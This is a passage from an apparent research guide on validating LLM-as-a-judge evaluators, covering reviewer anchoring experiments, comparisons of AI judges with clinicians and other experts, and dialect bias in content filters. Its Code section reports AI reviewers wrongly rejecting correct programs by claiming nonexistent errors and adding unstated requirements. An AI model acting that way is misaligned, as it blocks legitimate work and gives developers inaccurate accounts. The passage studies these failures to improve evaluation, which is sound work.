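| Basing decisions on data | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Unmet community needs | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Discussion of post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Llama's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's score rose on 19 of the 20 labels, even though the labels it assigned were the same in both comparisons.

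The assisted labels may have been better in some respects. A person choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one that applies, and a suggestion might be a useful reminder. Majorities applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four quotes without GPT-4's suggestions and to 19 with them. GPT-4 might have helped people notice that the label fit the additional quotes, or persuaded them to apply it wrongly. The task is subjective and has no answer key, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A developer who had collected only the assisted labels wouldn't have seen the difference at all.

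Consulting a second model wouldn't have settled it either. Schroeder and colleagues found that Llama's labels matched GPT-4's (average F1 of 0.62) more closely than either model's labels matched those of unaided people.

### From a suggestion to an inflated score

The judge in the earlier running example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60, with "pass" as the positive label, and 60% of the answers it grades are good. If reviewers see its verdicts first, the errors can spread as follows:

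1. **Suggestion.** The judge grades 1,000 answers and passes 700. It is wrong about 220, having passed 160 bad answers and rejected 60 good ones.
2. **Anchored labels.** Suppose the reviewers would have made no mistakes alone, but after seeing the verdicts they correct only half of the judge's errors of each kind.
3. **Reference set.** The developer saves the reviewed labels as the standard. They mark 650 answers as good, although only 600 are.
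4. **Inflated score.** The judge agrees with this standard on 89% of answers, although it is really right on 78%.
5. **Retraining.** The developer trains a new judge on the same labels. If it learns them perfectly, it will be right on 89% of these answers but appear to be right on all of them.

Retraining has improved the judge in this example because the reviewers corrected some errors, but the reference set can no longer reveal the errors that remain. Developers who put reviewers' corrections into the judge's prompt as examples risk the same result without retraining. The essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* calls reviewers' uncritical approval the "Rubber-Stamp Effect". Schroeder and colleagues demonstrated the steps up to the inflated score, but did not retrain a model on the labels.

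The statistical corrections described earlier can't remove this error, because they assume the human ratings are correct. With these contaminated labels, both Rogan-Gladen and PPI++ would converge on a pass rate of 65% instead of 60%. The judge would also seem to predict human ratings better than it does, with a squared correlation of 0.57 instead of 0.29. By Kim's formula, about 86 human ratings would then seem enough to match the precision of 200, when at least 143 are needed. A developer relying on this calculation would therefore collect too few human ratings.

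### Judging before or after the verdict

An obvious precaution is to ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the automated verdict. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this with criminal cases rather than AI outputs in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). In their first experiment, 150 people from Spain read three cases with witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also rated each case, correctly in the first two and wrongly in the third.

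One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66.2% of people who gave their own judgement first were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first.

The advantage mostly disappeared once the judge-first group saw the rating. Of its 74 members, 49 had judged the case correctly, but only 32 (43.2%) gave the correct answer when they confirmed or changed the AI's rating. That was not significantly better than the 34.2% in the other group at the same step.

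Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong rating outright, while 67 chose "medium", halfway between the AI's rating and the one the evidence supported. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites this work as evidence of blind agreement, but compromise was much more common. A developer who monitored only how often reviewers accepted the evaluator's verdicts would miss this effect.

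Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases, clearer evidence and a scale from 0 to 100. On the three cases that the AI got wrong, people who had seen its rating gave judgements 9 or 10 points closer to that rating than people who hadn't. But when they confirmed or changed the ratings, the groups again did about equally well. Of the people who judged first, 31.3% got all three cases right, compared with 29.5% of the other group.

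Earlier experiments were more favourable to judging first. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen in which people were most accurate when they made a forecast, saw an algorithm's forecast and then revised their own. In another, by Buçinca and colleagues, people who chose first were less likely to follow wrong advice. It is therefore uncertain whether judging first improves the final decision. The first judgement is still useful as a reference rating if the developer saves it separately from the revised one.

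### Biases that remain after the AI has gone

Reviewers who have worked with an evaluator may no longer be independent of it, even when its verdicts are hidden. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue, each a grid of dark and light cells. The diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. People found this easy, and participants had to pass a practice test first.

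The fictitious AI classified 50 of 60 pictures correctly and misclassified the other ten, which had 40% dark cells. In the first experiment, 169 students classified the pictures with or without the AI's suggestions. On the ten pictures the AI misclassified, assisted students averaged 2.21 errors, compared with 0.69 for unassisted students.

The second experiment, with 199 people, added 25 pictures that everyone classified without the AI. On the kind of picture that the AI had got wrong, the assisted group's error rate was 35% with the AI and 18% afterwards, without it. The unaided group's rates were 6% and 5%. The assisted group also classified more of the evenly mixed pictures in the direction of the AI's bias (2.91 out of five, compared with 2.15 in the unaided group), although they had never seen it classify such a picture.

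In the third experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without the AI, in one order or the other. Those who started with the AI had an error rate of 37% on the affected pictures, which fell only to 33% after the AI was removed. Those who started without it had an error rate of 7%, which rose to 37% when the AI's suggestions appeared, despite their practice at doing the task correctly. About 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, but many of them followed it anyway.

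The unaided pictures came straight after the assisted ones, so these experiments don't show how long the bias lasts. Some participants may also have concluded that a diagnostic system had information the instructions left out. Still, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a similar effect in a range of tasks, where people who repeatedly interacted with a biased AI became more biased themselves. Hiding the evaluator's latest verdict from its regular reviewers may therefore not be enough for an audit sample, and it is safer to use raters who haven't recently worked with the evaluator.

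### Remedies and their costs

**Hiding the verdict** is the simplest way to keep it from influencing reference ratings, but people must then rate every item unaided, which limits how many they can rate. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 480 responses from language models. The paper's author, an econometrics expert, rated 50 of them with the column of Claude's scores hidden. All 50 came from one model in one experimental condition, so they could not validate Claude's scores for the other models.

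However, hiding the verdict may not cost any time per item. The usual argument for showing it is that confirming is faster than rating, and Schroeder and colleagues found no such saving. (Showing evidence without a verdict, as in the DeepMind experiment, is a compromise between hiding everything and showing everything.)

Teams that replace the human reviewer with a second LLM judge should hide the first judge's score from the second judge too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that a judge's score is less independent when its prompt includes earlier scores. A second judge's agreement with a score is therefore weak evidence that the score is right if that score was in its prompt.

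Having reviewers judge first also preserves an independent rating, and the automated verdict can still reveal things they missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels the personal attributes of speakers in several languages, annotators saw the language models' labels only after recording their own. In several cases, a model's label reflected a cue the annotators had overlooked, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. An expert then reviewed a set of items chosen mainly for disagreement and decided the final labels.

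This takes more work than plain human rating, because someone must also settle the disagreements. In the running example, a perfect reviewer would disagree with the judge on 22% of answers, and each of those would need a second look. Reviewing only disagreements also misses errors that the person and the machine both made. Experiments by Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person who made the first judgement shouldn't settle the disagreement. The team proposes that people decide first, an AI gives a second opinion, and an outside auditor or committee examines any differences.

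**Asking for reasons** is meant to make reviewers think before they agree. None of these experiments tested written reasons, but one suggests how asking for them could backfire. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This requirement made them more likely to accept wrong figures.

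A form that asks for a reason only when the reviewer overrules the evaluator would create the same incentive, because agreeing would be the quickest way to finish. Asking for a reason either way would remove that incentive but slow down every review. None of these experiments tested whether it helps reviewers catch more errors. Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, which had no consistent effect.

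**Seeding known errors** means mixing deliberately wrong verdicts, or outputs whose correct label is already known, into the review queue. Beck and colleagues tested something similar by making the first three of ten suggestions either all right or all wrong. However, their main findings concern the burden of making corrections and people's attitudes, not these early errors. Vicente and Matute (2026) review some earlier studies in which people who saw an AI fail at the start followed it less afterwards. They also warn that a bad first impression can make people reject good advice.

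Seeded errors are more clearly useful for measuring reviewers' performance. If a developer seeds 50 errors and reviewers catch 35, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 57 to 83%. Experts have to spend time preparing the errors, and reviewers have to spend time checking them. The estimate can also be too high, because invented errors may be easier to spot than the evaluator's real ones. The developer must also remove any false labels from the data before using it as a reference set.

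**Warnings** are easy to add, but their effect is unreliable. Vicente and Matute (2026) added them to the tissue task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In the first experiment, with 175 students, the warning said that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the second and third, with 198 and 243 people, it said only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows error rates on the kind of picture the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

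| Experiment | With AI, no warning | With AI, warned | AI removed, no warning | AI removed, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 29% | 13% | 19% | 7% |
| Second | about 30% | 17% | about 28% | about 14% |
| Third | 35% | 32% | 24% | 15% |

The third experiment was a preregistered replication of the second, and the warning's benefit while the AI was present almost disappeared. The experiment also included a group who never had the AI's help, and their error rate on these pictures was 4% at the start and 6% at the end. Once the AI was removed, the unwarned group differed significantly from this unaided group and the warned group did not, so Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still reduced the bias people carried over. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for this benefit is weak.

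The wording in the first experiment may matter. A third group received the same information phrased as 80% of recommendations being correct. Their error rate with the AI was 20%, which was between those of the other two groups and not significantly different from either in the comparisons that Vicente and Matute report. Knowing the AI's error rate was not enough in any case, because reviewers also need to know which verdicts are wrong. In the third experiment, people who noticed errors estimated the AI's error rate at about 20% on average, close to the true 17%, but many people still followed its wrong advice.

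Choosing different reviewers might help more. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. The researchers asked about these attitudes a week before the task, so the task could not have shaped the answers. The result doesn't prove that scepticism improves checking, or that training people to be sceptical would work. It could still be used to avoid review teams made up only of people who are enthusiastic about the evaluator.

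### When anchoring does less harm

Anchoring is less of a problem when a verdict can be checked against something other than the reviewer's opinion. If a reviewer accepts a wrong verdict on a piece of code, running the code may expose the mistake later, but there may be no similar test for a questionable label of a speaker's motives.

But people don't always check an answer, even when they can. The emissions figures in the experiment by Beck and colleagues were in the tables, and Vicente and Matute's participants only had to see which colour was more common. In both cases, suggestions still led some people to wrong answers they could have avoided. Anchoring does less harm if the developer records the result of the check itself, such as the output of a test or the relevant line of the document, instead of only asking the reviewer whether the verdict seems right.

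The harm also depends on what the labels are for. If they are used only to decide individual cases, moving reviewers towards an accurate evaluator's verdicts can improve the decisions. In the DeepMind experiment, seeing the machine's reasoning and verdicts hurt reviewers' accuracy when the machine was wrong slightly more than it helped when the machine was right. Such a display improves overall accuracy if the machine is right on somewhat more than half of the cases people review. A moderation team might reasonably accept this if all errors are equally serious.

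Showing reviewers the verdict first does more harm than good when they are producing reference ratings. These ratings are meant to show where the evaluator is wrong, and in those cases the verdict pulls reviewers away from the right answer. A developer could therefore show verdicts to the people who handle daily decisions and hide them from a separate group who rate the audit sample.

### What these experiments leave unknown about experts

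Almost everyone in these experiments was a student or a member of the public recruited online, working for less than an hour on an unfamiliar task. Specialists might rely less on a suggestion because they can recognise a bad one. Schroeder and colleagues say that domain experts, or members of the community under discussion, might behave differently from their annotators.

Evidence from other fields gives some reason to doubt that expertise protects reviewers from bad automated advice. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment on responses to mental health emergencies in which biased recommendations strongly influenced both experts and non-experts. In another study they cite, wrong AI advice made clinicians less accurate at choosing antidepressants. Agudo and colleagues used laypeople partly because earlier work on algorithms in the justice system had found that professionals behaved much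 like them. But these studies concern decisions about patients and defendants, and an expert who checks an LLM judge's scores has a different task, often with a long text to read before forming any opinion.

Working conditions also differ. Experts may be accountable for their decisions, which could make them more careful or more reluctant to contradict an official system. They may also review hundreds of items under time pressure, and Beck and colleagues cite evidence that anchoring grows when people have less time. In Catalonia, officials who use RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to figures cited by Agudo and colleagues. They could be relying on it too much, or most cases could be easy. To find out, researchers would need professionals to judge some of the same cases without seeing the tool's answer. They would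 need to do the same with experts who review LLM judges.

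## Comparisons of automated evaluators with experts, field by field

Several research teams have had experts and LLM judges rate the same outputs separately. Agreement between them varies by field, from little better than chance to more than 90%. The task seems to explain more of this range than the choice of model does. Judges agree with experts most when someone has already worked out what a right answer must contain, and least when raters have to decide for themselves what matters.

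### Questions from Rwandan health workers

The most detailed comparison comes from Rwanda, where community health workers wrote questions they might ask when treating a patient, and local clinicians and five language models answered them. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) then had six clinicians and five LLM judges rate about 3,000 answers to 524 of the questions (*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*).

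The six clinicians were bilingual general practitioners with three to five years' experience. They worked in two teams of three, each taking half the questions. In each team, two members scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including omission of important information, likelihood of harm, understanding of the local context and potential for demographic bias. They then discussed any scores more than one point apart, with the third member supervising. The researchers dropped 18 cases that discussion couldn't settle. Each automated judge received the same rubric, four examples with human scores and an instruction to ignore length.

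The team chose its test of equivalence in advance. For each criterion, a statistical model estimated the judge's and the clinicians' average scores. The judge counted as equivalent if there was at least a 95% probability that the two averages were within 0.2 points of each other. It counted as lenient if there was a 95% probability that its average was more than 0.2 points above the clinicians', and as harsh if there was a 95% probability that it was more than 0.2 points below. Any other result was inconclusive.

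The last three columns of the table give odds ratios. In the length column, a ratio of 2 means that the odds of a higher score double with each standard deviation of extra length. "Own kind" means answers from the same family of models or, for the clinicians, from other clinicians.

| Rater | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Higher scores than clinicians | Higher scores for longer answers | Higher scores for own kind |
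|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | 0.88 | 2.57 | no such answers |
| MedGemma | 3 | above 1 | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 2 or 1 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 5.81 | 3.38 | 1.66 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | above 1 | 1.98 | 1.05 |
| Clinicians | – | – | 1.20 | 2.65 |

The paper reports two matches for GPT-5 in its results but only one in its discussion. With all the criteria combined, no judge was equivalent to the clinicians. Claude came closest, but the 95% interval for its ratio ran from 0.71 to 1.08, and equivalence required the interval to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

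This test compares averages, so a judge could match the clinicians' average score and still disagree with them about which answers were good. On individual answers, the average weighted kappa, which counts large differences as worse than small ones, was 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians, and 0.53 between two judges. The figure for clinicians is based on scores they had already discussed, so their independent ratings may have agreed even less. On another measure, Krippendorff's alpha, the clinicians as a group were slightly more consistent than the judges (0.55 against 0.50).

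The effect of length shows that a judge can match experts on average for partly the wrong reasons. Longer answers may be better, and the clinicians favoured them slightly. Claude matched the clinicians on the most criteria but favoured long answers far more than they did, despite the instruction to ignore length. Every judge except GPT-5 was also too lenient about irrelevant content, but the judges showed no such pattern for missing content. A rubric with a single completeness score, like that of the medical benchmark MedHELM, would hide this difference.

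The clinicians had the strongest preference for answers from their own group. That could be favouritism, or the clinicians' answers may have suited Rwandan practice better, and the ratio can't distinguish between the two. If it was favouritism, a judge that treated human and machine answers equally would look less accurate than it was.

Williams and colleagues also averaged the judges' scores into juries, so that harsh judges could balance lenient ones. A jury that gave all five judges equal weight matched the clinicians on one criterion. The best jury, which relied mostly on Claude and Gemini, matched them on five. That result is probably optimistic, because the team fitted the jury's weights to the same clinicians' scores it used to test the jury.

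Weighting the judges' scores differently could not have corrected their ratings of demographic bias. The clinicians found some bias in the answers, but virtually all the judges gave every answer a perfect score. Averaging can cancel errors in opposite directions, but these were all in the same direction. The study has no independent standard to show that the clinicians were right each time. Even so, a health service that relied on these judges would have had no sign that anything needed investigating.

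Most judges were less accurate in Kinyarwanda than in English. The gap between the judge's average and the clinicians' widened by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude, but narrowed by 0.13 for GPT-OSS. The gap barely changed for the juries. The Kinyarwanda sample had only 108 questions, which differed from the English ones, so some of these shifts may have little to do with language.

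Rating an answer cost $9.17 with clinicians and about $0.12 with Claude, the most expensive AI judge. At those prices, rating 3,000 answers would cost about $27,500 with clinicians and $360 with Claude. Newer versions have since replaced GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The team used one simple prompt and suggests that adding Rwandan clinical guidelines might have narrowed the gap between the AI judges and the clinicians.

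### Criteria written for a single case

OpenAI reported much closer agreement on HealthBench, its 2025 benchmark of medical answers. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-4.1, an older model than GPT-5, matched human experts on all 34 criteria tested. The two studies differ most obviously in their rubrics. The Rwandan team applied the same eleven criteria to every answer, on a five-point scale. For HealthBench, clinicians wrote criteria for each case, and the judge marked each one as met or not met. A criterion might require an answer to state which medication to take and at what dose.

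A general criterion such as "omission of important information" requires the judge to work out what was important for this patient, which takes expertise the judge may lack. A case-specific criterion already contains that expertise, so the judge only has to check whether the text gives the dose. Yes-or-no marks also leave less room for differences in severity than numeric scores do. With numeric scores, a clinician and a judge may both notice that the dose is missing, but one gives the answer a 3 and the other a 2.

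The two studies also used different questions, models and tests of equivalence, so comparing them doesn't show how much the rubric mattered. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison, because the same experts used both forms of rubric on the same answers. The researchers, from the company Sovrano AI, recruited 47 people with business experience in Europe, who wrote 413 questions based on real cases. Two experts rated each of six models' answers, using a general rubric with five attributes and a checklist of 5 to 10 points the question's author considered essential. The work took more than 4,000 hours.

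The experts agreed with each other more when they used the checklist than when they used the rubric. The correlation between two experts' scores was 0.52 for the checklist and 0.29 for the rubric. For rankings of the six answers based on those scores, the correlation was 0.43 for the checklist and 0.35 for the rubric (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The choice between checklist and rubric made less difference to the LLM judge, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its rankings correlated with an individual expert's at 0.51 for the checklist and 0.48 for the rubric.

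The judge therefore agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Arnal and colleagues call this an artefact of the judge's more widely spread scores. Noise in the experts' rankings could also explain it. If each ranking combines a view that most experts share with a good deal of personal variation, a judge that consistently tracks the shared view will agree with each expert more than two experts agree with each other. Such a judge would predict expert opinion well, but its scores could still be on the wrong scale.

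The judge scored the strongest model higher than the experts did, and the weakest model lower. On the rubric, experts gave the strongest, Fable 5, an average of 4.14 and the weakest, Mistral Large, 3.04, while the judge gave them 4.54 and 2.72. The judge also credited Mistral Large with 27.2% of the checklist, compared with the experts' 37.8%. It put all six models in the same order as the experts, so a developer could have used it to choose a model. However, with a pass mark of 3 on the rubric, Mistral Large would have passed on the experts' average but failed on the judge's.

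An expert must write case-specific criteria for every question, and the criteria can't catch faults the expert didn't anticipate, such as a demographic bias. They are also of little use for monitoring live conversations, where nobody knows the questions in advance.

### Replies to surgical patients

For live questions, a developer can give the judge a fixed procedure and relevant evidence instead. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested this approach on a Mayo Clinic chatbot that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. The judge, Google's gemini-2.5-flash, follows these steps:

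1. It decides whether the question is one the chatbot is meant to answer.
2. If it is, the judge decides whether the reply is accurate, complete and safe, using approved clinical guidance that the system supplies.
3. If it isn't, the judge decides whether the chatbot properly declined or redirected the patient.

The researchers refined the prompt on 132 simulated questions, then left it unchanged for the test on 1,285 exchanges with 112 patients. Two physicians labelled each exchange independently and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. The judge used the same four labels, and its choice matched the physicians' in 93.1% of exchanges (kappa = 0.85).

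With "faulty reply" as the positive label, the judge flagged 322 of the 357 replies that physicians found faulty, a sensitivity of 90.2%. It also flagged 50 of the 928 good replies, a specificity of 94.6%. Physicians who read only the flagged replies would read 29% of all replies and see 90% of the faulty ones. This is far better than in the earlier worked example of harmful content, mainly because 28% of these replies were faulty, while only 1% of the content in that example was harmful. Even so, about one in 26 of the unflagged replies would be faulty, so physicians would still need to read a random sample of them.

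Collaco and colleagues examined the 50 false alarms. In half of them, the judge flagged the reply as incomplete or not specific enough. In another ten, it flagged generic or overcautious advice to seek emergency care. The 35 missed faults matter more to patients, but the researchers did not analyse them in the same way. In seven of these, the judge wrongly classed a question as outside the chatbot's remit and accepted the reply.

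The chatbot and the judge both run on gemini-2.5-flash, so the judge may miss some of the errors the chatbot tends to make. Patients often contributed several exchanges, which makes the results less certain than their confidence intervals suggest. The result applies only to this combination of model, prompt and guidance, and Google has since released newer Flash models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model of the same generation, was the most lenient judge in the Rwandan study, so the decision steps and clinical guidance probably explain much of the smaller model's success. However, the two studies also used different questions.

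Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists and wrote 25 questions for each field. When LLM judges chose the better of two answers, they agreed with the experts' overall preference in 68% of cases in dietetics and 64% in mental health, where about 50% would be expected by chance. The models of that time are long out of date, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

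### Literature reviews

The quality of a literature review depends on how well it organises a field and identifies what is missing, which is difficult to assess with a checklist. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people who had written AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. Each expert compared two anonymous drafts on literature coverage, support for claims, structure, research suggestions and overall usefulness. On each criterion, they could choose either draft, call a tie or reject both. The team collected about 3,000 such judgements.

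An LLM judge, Qwen3-235B, then compared the drafts in 500 of these pairs. The table shows agreement between Qwen3 and the experts, between two experts, and between Qwen3 and a second LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Criterion | Judge and expert | Two experts | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 59% | 83% | 78% |
| Support for claims | 55% | 56% | 75% |
| Structure | 60% | 64% | 75% |
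| Research suggestions | 62% | 56% | 74% |
| Overall usefulness | 61% | 86% | 75% |

The judge's figures slightly understate its performance, because it had to pick a draft every time and received only half credit whenever the experts had called a tie or rejected both. The 25-point gap on overall usefulness is probably too large for this to explain. On support for claims and research suggestions, the experts agreed with each other so little that one expert's opinion is a poor standard for any judge. The judges agreed with each other much more, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a shared preference for fluent, well-formatted text.

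Most of the disagreement about rankings concerned drafts written by people. The experts ranked the human drafts first, while the judge ranked them eighth out of ten. In the experts' decisive comparisons, AI systems beat the human drafts only 23% of the time. Among the nine AI systems alone, the published ratings from the experts and the judge gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97 on overall usefulness. A developer might therefore get a sound ranking of AI systems from this judge, even though its individual verdicts are unreliable, but would get a badly wrong answer about whether AI systems had caught up with human authors.

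The team improved the judge by giving it examples of expert verdicts on similar drafts and research suggestions taken from human drafts. The correlation between the judge's and the experts' rankings rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on overall usefulness and from 0.43 to 0.84 on research suggestions. (The published ratings would give 0.64 rather than 0.47 with human drafts included, so the team probably calculated the 0.47 on different data.) Examples matched to the draft worked better than random ones, and the method also helped other judge models. Part of the gain on research suggestions may have come from the judge learning to recognise human drafts, because it had seen suggestions from them, rather than learning to recognise good suggestions.

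Qwen3-235B is more than a year old. The team also saw the same gap between ordinary and improved judging with GPT, Claude and Llama models.

### Code

LLM reviewers of code often reject programs that are correct. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks from public benchmarks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. The models had to decide, without running each program, whether it met its written description. Jin and Chen used three prompts, one asking only for a verdict, another for a verdict and an explanation, and the longest for a verdict, an explanation and a corrected program.

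The table shows GPT-4o's results on correct programs from two of the benchmarks.

| Prompt | Correct HumanEval programs rejected | Correct MBPP programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 26.2% | 35.9% |
| Verdict and explanation | 58.5% | 74.1% |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 73.2% | 87.9% |

The longer prompts caught more faults. On MBPP, GPT-4o missed 19 faulty programs with the shortest prompt and almost none with the longest. But it also rejected 451 correct programs with the longest prompt, up from 184 with the shortest, or about 14 extra false alarms for each additional fault caught. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less, though both rejected at least a fifth of the correct programs in every test. Results for the two smaller open models were less consistent.

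Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave when they wrongly rejected a program. In almost half, the models claimed a logical error that wasn't there, and in another 14% they added a requirement that wasn't in the description. When models correctly rejected a faulty program, they nearly always described the symptom correctly but identified the type of fault in only 38 to 75% of cases, so a programmer who trusted the explanation could spend time looking for the wrong bug.

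Jin and Chen ran tests on both the original program and the model's proposed fix, and overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix made no useful difference. Averaged over the five models, wrong rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, while missed faults usually rose slightly. These results probably overstate the benefit in ordinary work, because the method used each benchmark's own tests, which come close to defining which programs are correct. Programmers rarely have tests that good for new code.

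The benchmark's labels are also imperfect. No expert checked whether each description was complete, and a model may reasonably reject a program if the description allows more than one reading. The tested models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 are several generations old, so the exact rates are out of date. Developers can easily repeat the prompt comparison on a newer model, and should do so before asking a code reviewer for explanations and fixes.

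### Data analysis with reference answers

LLM judges can be very accurate when they only have to compare an answer with a known solution. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on long data analyses in which later questions depend on earlier results. Each of the 2,225 questions has a reference answer from code that the researchers ran and checked. DeepSeek V4-Pro judged whether the agent's answer was consistent with the reference. In a blind audit, people agreed with 93.1% of its verdicts (kappa 0.86).

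This judge model, the newest in any of these studies, is the same one used in EuroExec, where it had no reference answer and its scores differed noticeably from the experts'. Its success here shows that it can reliably match answers to a reference. But if the reference code contains an error, the judge will reject the right answer and accept the wrong one, and an audit that only compares answers with references will miss both mistakes.

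The figures from such an audit also depend on how the auditors chose their sample. The reported agreement and kappa together imply that about half of the audited answers were right, as one would expect if the auditors had drawn equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers. Sampling equally is a sensible way to check both kinds of verdict, but it doesn't measure sensitivity directly.

Suppose a judge accepts only 10% of all answers, and auditors check 225 of the accepted answers and 225 of the rejected ones. They agree with 419 of the 450 verdicts, but find that 15 of the accepted answers were wrong and 16 of the rejected ones were right. The results below treat "right" as the positive label.

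| | In the sample of 450 | Per 1,000 answers overall |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and right | 210 | 93 |
| Accepted and wrong | 15 | 7 |
| Rejected and right | 16 | 64 |
| Rejected and wrong | 209 | 836 |
| Sensitivity | 93% | 59% |
| Specificity | 93% | 99% |
| Kappa | 0.86 | 0.69 |

The sample shows how often the judge's acceptances and rejections are correct. But rejections make up 90% of all verdicts and only half of the sample, so the sample contains too few of the correct answers that the judge rejected. To estimate sensitivity, the auditors must weight each group by its share of all verdicts, as in the earlier audit of security rules. On LongDS-Bench itself, the correction would be small, because the judge accepted roughly 30 to 50% of each model's answers.

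The same paper also shows that an audit's result can depend on whether the auditors see the evaluator's verdict. The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to sort the agents' wrong answers by cause. People who labelled 200 of these answers without seeing Codex's label agreed with it in 81.5% of cases. For another 200, they saw the label and the evidence for it, and agreed in 89.0%, even though the researchers had tried to include borderline cases in that sample. The evidence may have helped them, but anchoring on Codex's label would also produce an increase.

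### Choosing the reviewers

The Rwandan, surgical, literature-review and business studies show what reviewers would need to know to catch the judge's typical mistakes. Because they used only expert raters, they don't show how much worse other people would have done. A physician from another country might not notice the demographic bias that Rwandan clinicians saw, and an AI researcher from a different subfield might miss a gap in a literature review. Experience of the particular setting may therefore matter as much as a professional qualification.

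Where experts often disagree, as they did on research suggestions, several of them should rate each output independently. If experts might prefer an output because a colleague wrote it, hiding the author's identity is a sensible precaution.

Where an expert has written a checklist or reference answer, a less specialised person could probably do much of the checking. That would leave experts more time to write criteria and look for faults the criteria don't cover, but none of these studies tested this division of work.

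The last column of the table is a judgement based on the mistakes each study found. The agreement figures use different measures, so they cannot be compared across rows.

| Field | Automated evaluator | Agreement with the standard | Typical miss | Reviewer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care in Rwanda | Claude Opus 4.1, the best of five (superseded) | Equivalent averages on 4 of 11 criteria | Demographic bias, irrelevant content | Clinicians who know the local setting and language |
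| Surgical patients' questions | gemini-2.5-flash with clinical guidance (superseded) | 93.1%, kappa 0.85 | About one faulty reply in ten | Physicians, for flagged replies and a random sample of the rest |
| Dietetics and mental health | LLM judges from 2024 (superseded) | 68% and 64% of preferences | Experts' preferences between two answers | Dietitians or clinical psychologists |
| Business decisions | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Rank correlation of 0.47 to 0.51 with one expert | Exaggerated differences between models | At least two people with experience of the field and market |
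| Literature reviews | Qwen3-235B (over a year old) | 61% on overall usefulness | The value of human drafts | Several researchers from the same subfield |
| Code | GPT-4o (superseded) | Wrongly rejected 26 to 88% of correct programs | Faults and requirements that don't exist | A programmer who knows the purpose of the code and can run it |
| Data analysis | DeepSeek V4-Pro with reference answers | 93.1%, kappa 0.86 | Errors in the reference answer | A data analyst, to check the references |

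## Tests for bias in classifiers and judges

An automated evaluator can agree well with experts overall and still make most of its mistakes on one language, one dialect or one style of answer. Its errors are biased if they depend on a feature that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order in which a judge reads two answers. Even if reviewers correct many biased verdicts one at a time, one group can remain several times worse off than another.

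### How researchers measure bias

The most direct test changes one feature of a text and keeps its meaning the same. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) applied this test to filters that screen requests for AI-generated images. An open-source filter called NSFW-T gave a harmless request describing a boy doing a skateboard trick a toxicity score of 0.05 in standard American English and 0.92 in African American English, where anything above 0.5 counts as toxic. To check whether the filter was simply reacting to unfamiliar text, the researchers also added random typos to the standard version until it differed from the original about as much as the dialect version did. The version with typos scored 0.04.

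This method depends on how well the two versions match. Earlier audits used a set of paired tweets in which crowdworkers had "translated" African American English into standard English. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) argues that these pairs don't measure what the auditors wanted to measure. In the image study, GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect versions and another model translated them back to check their meaning, but no native speakers reviewed them.

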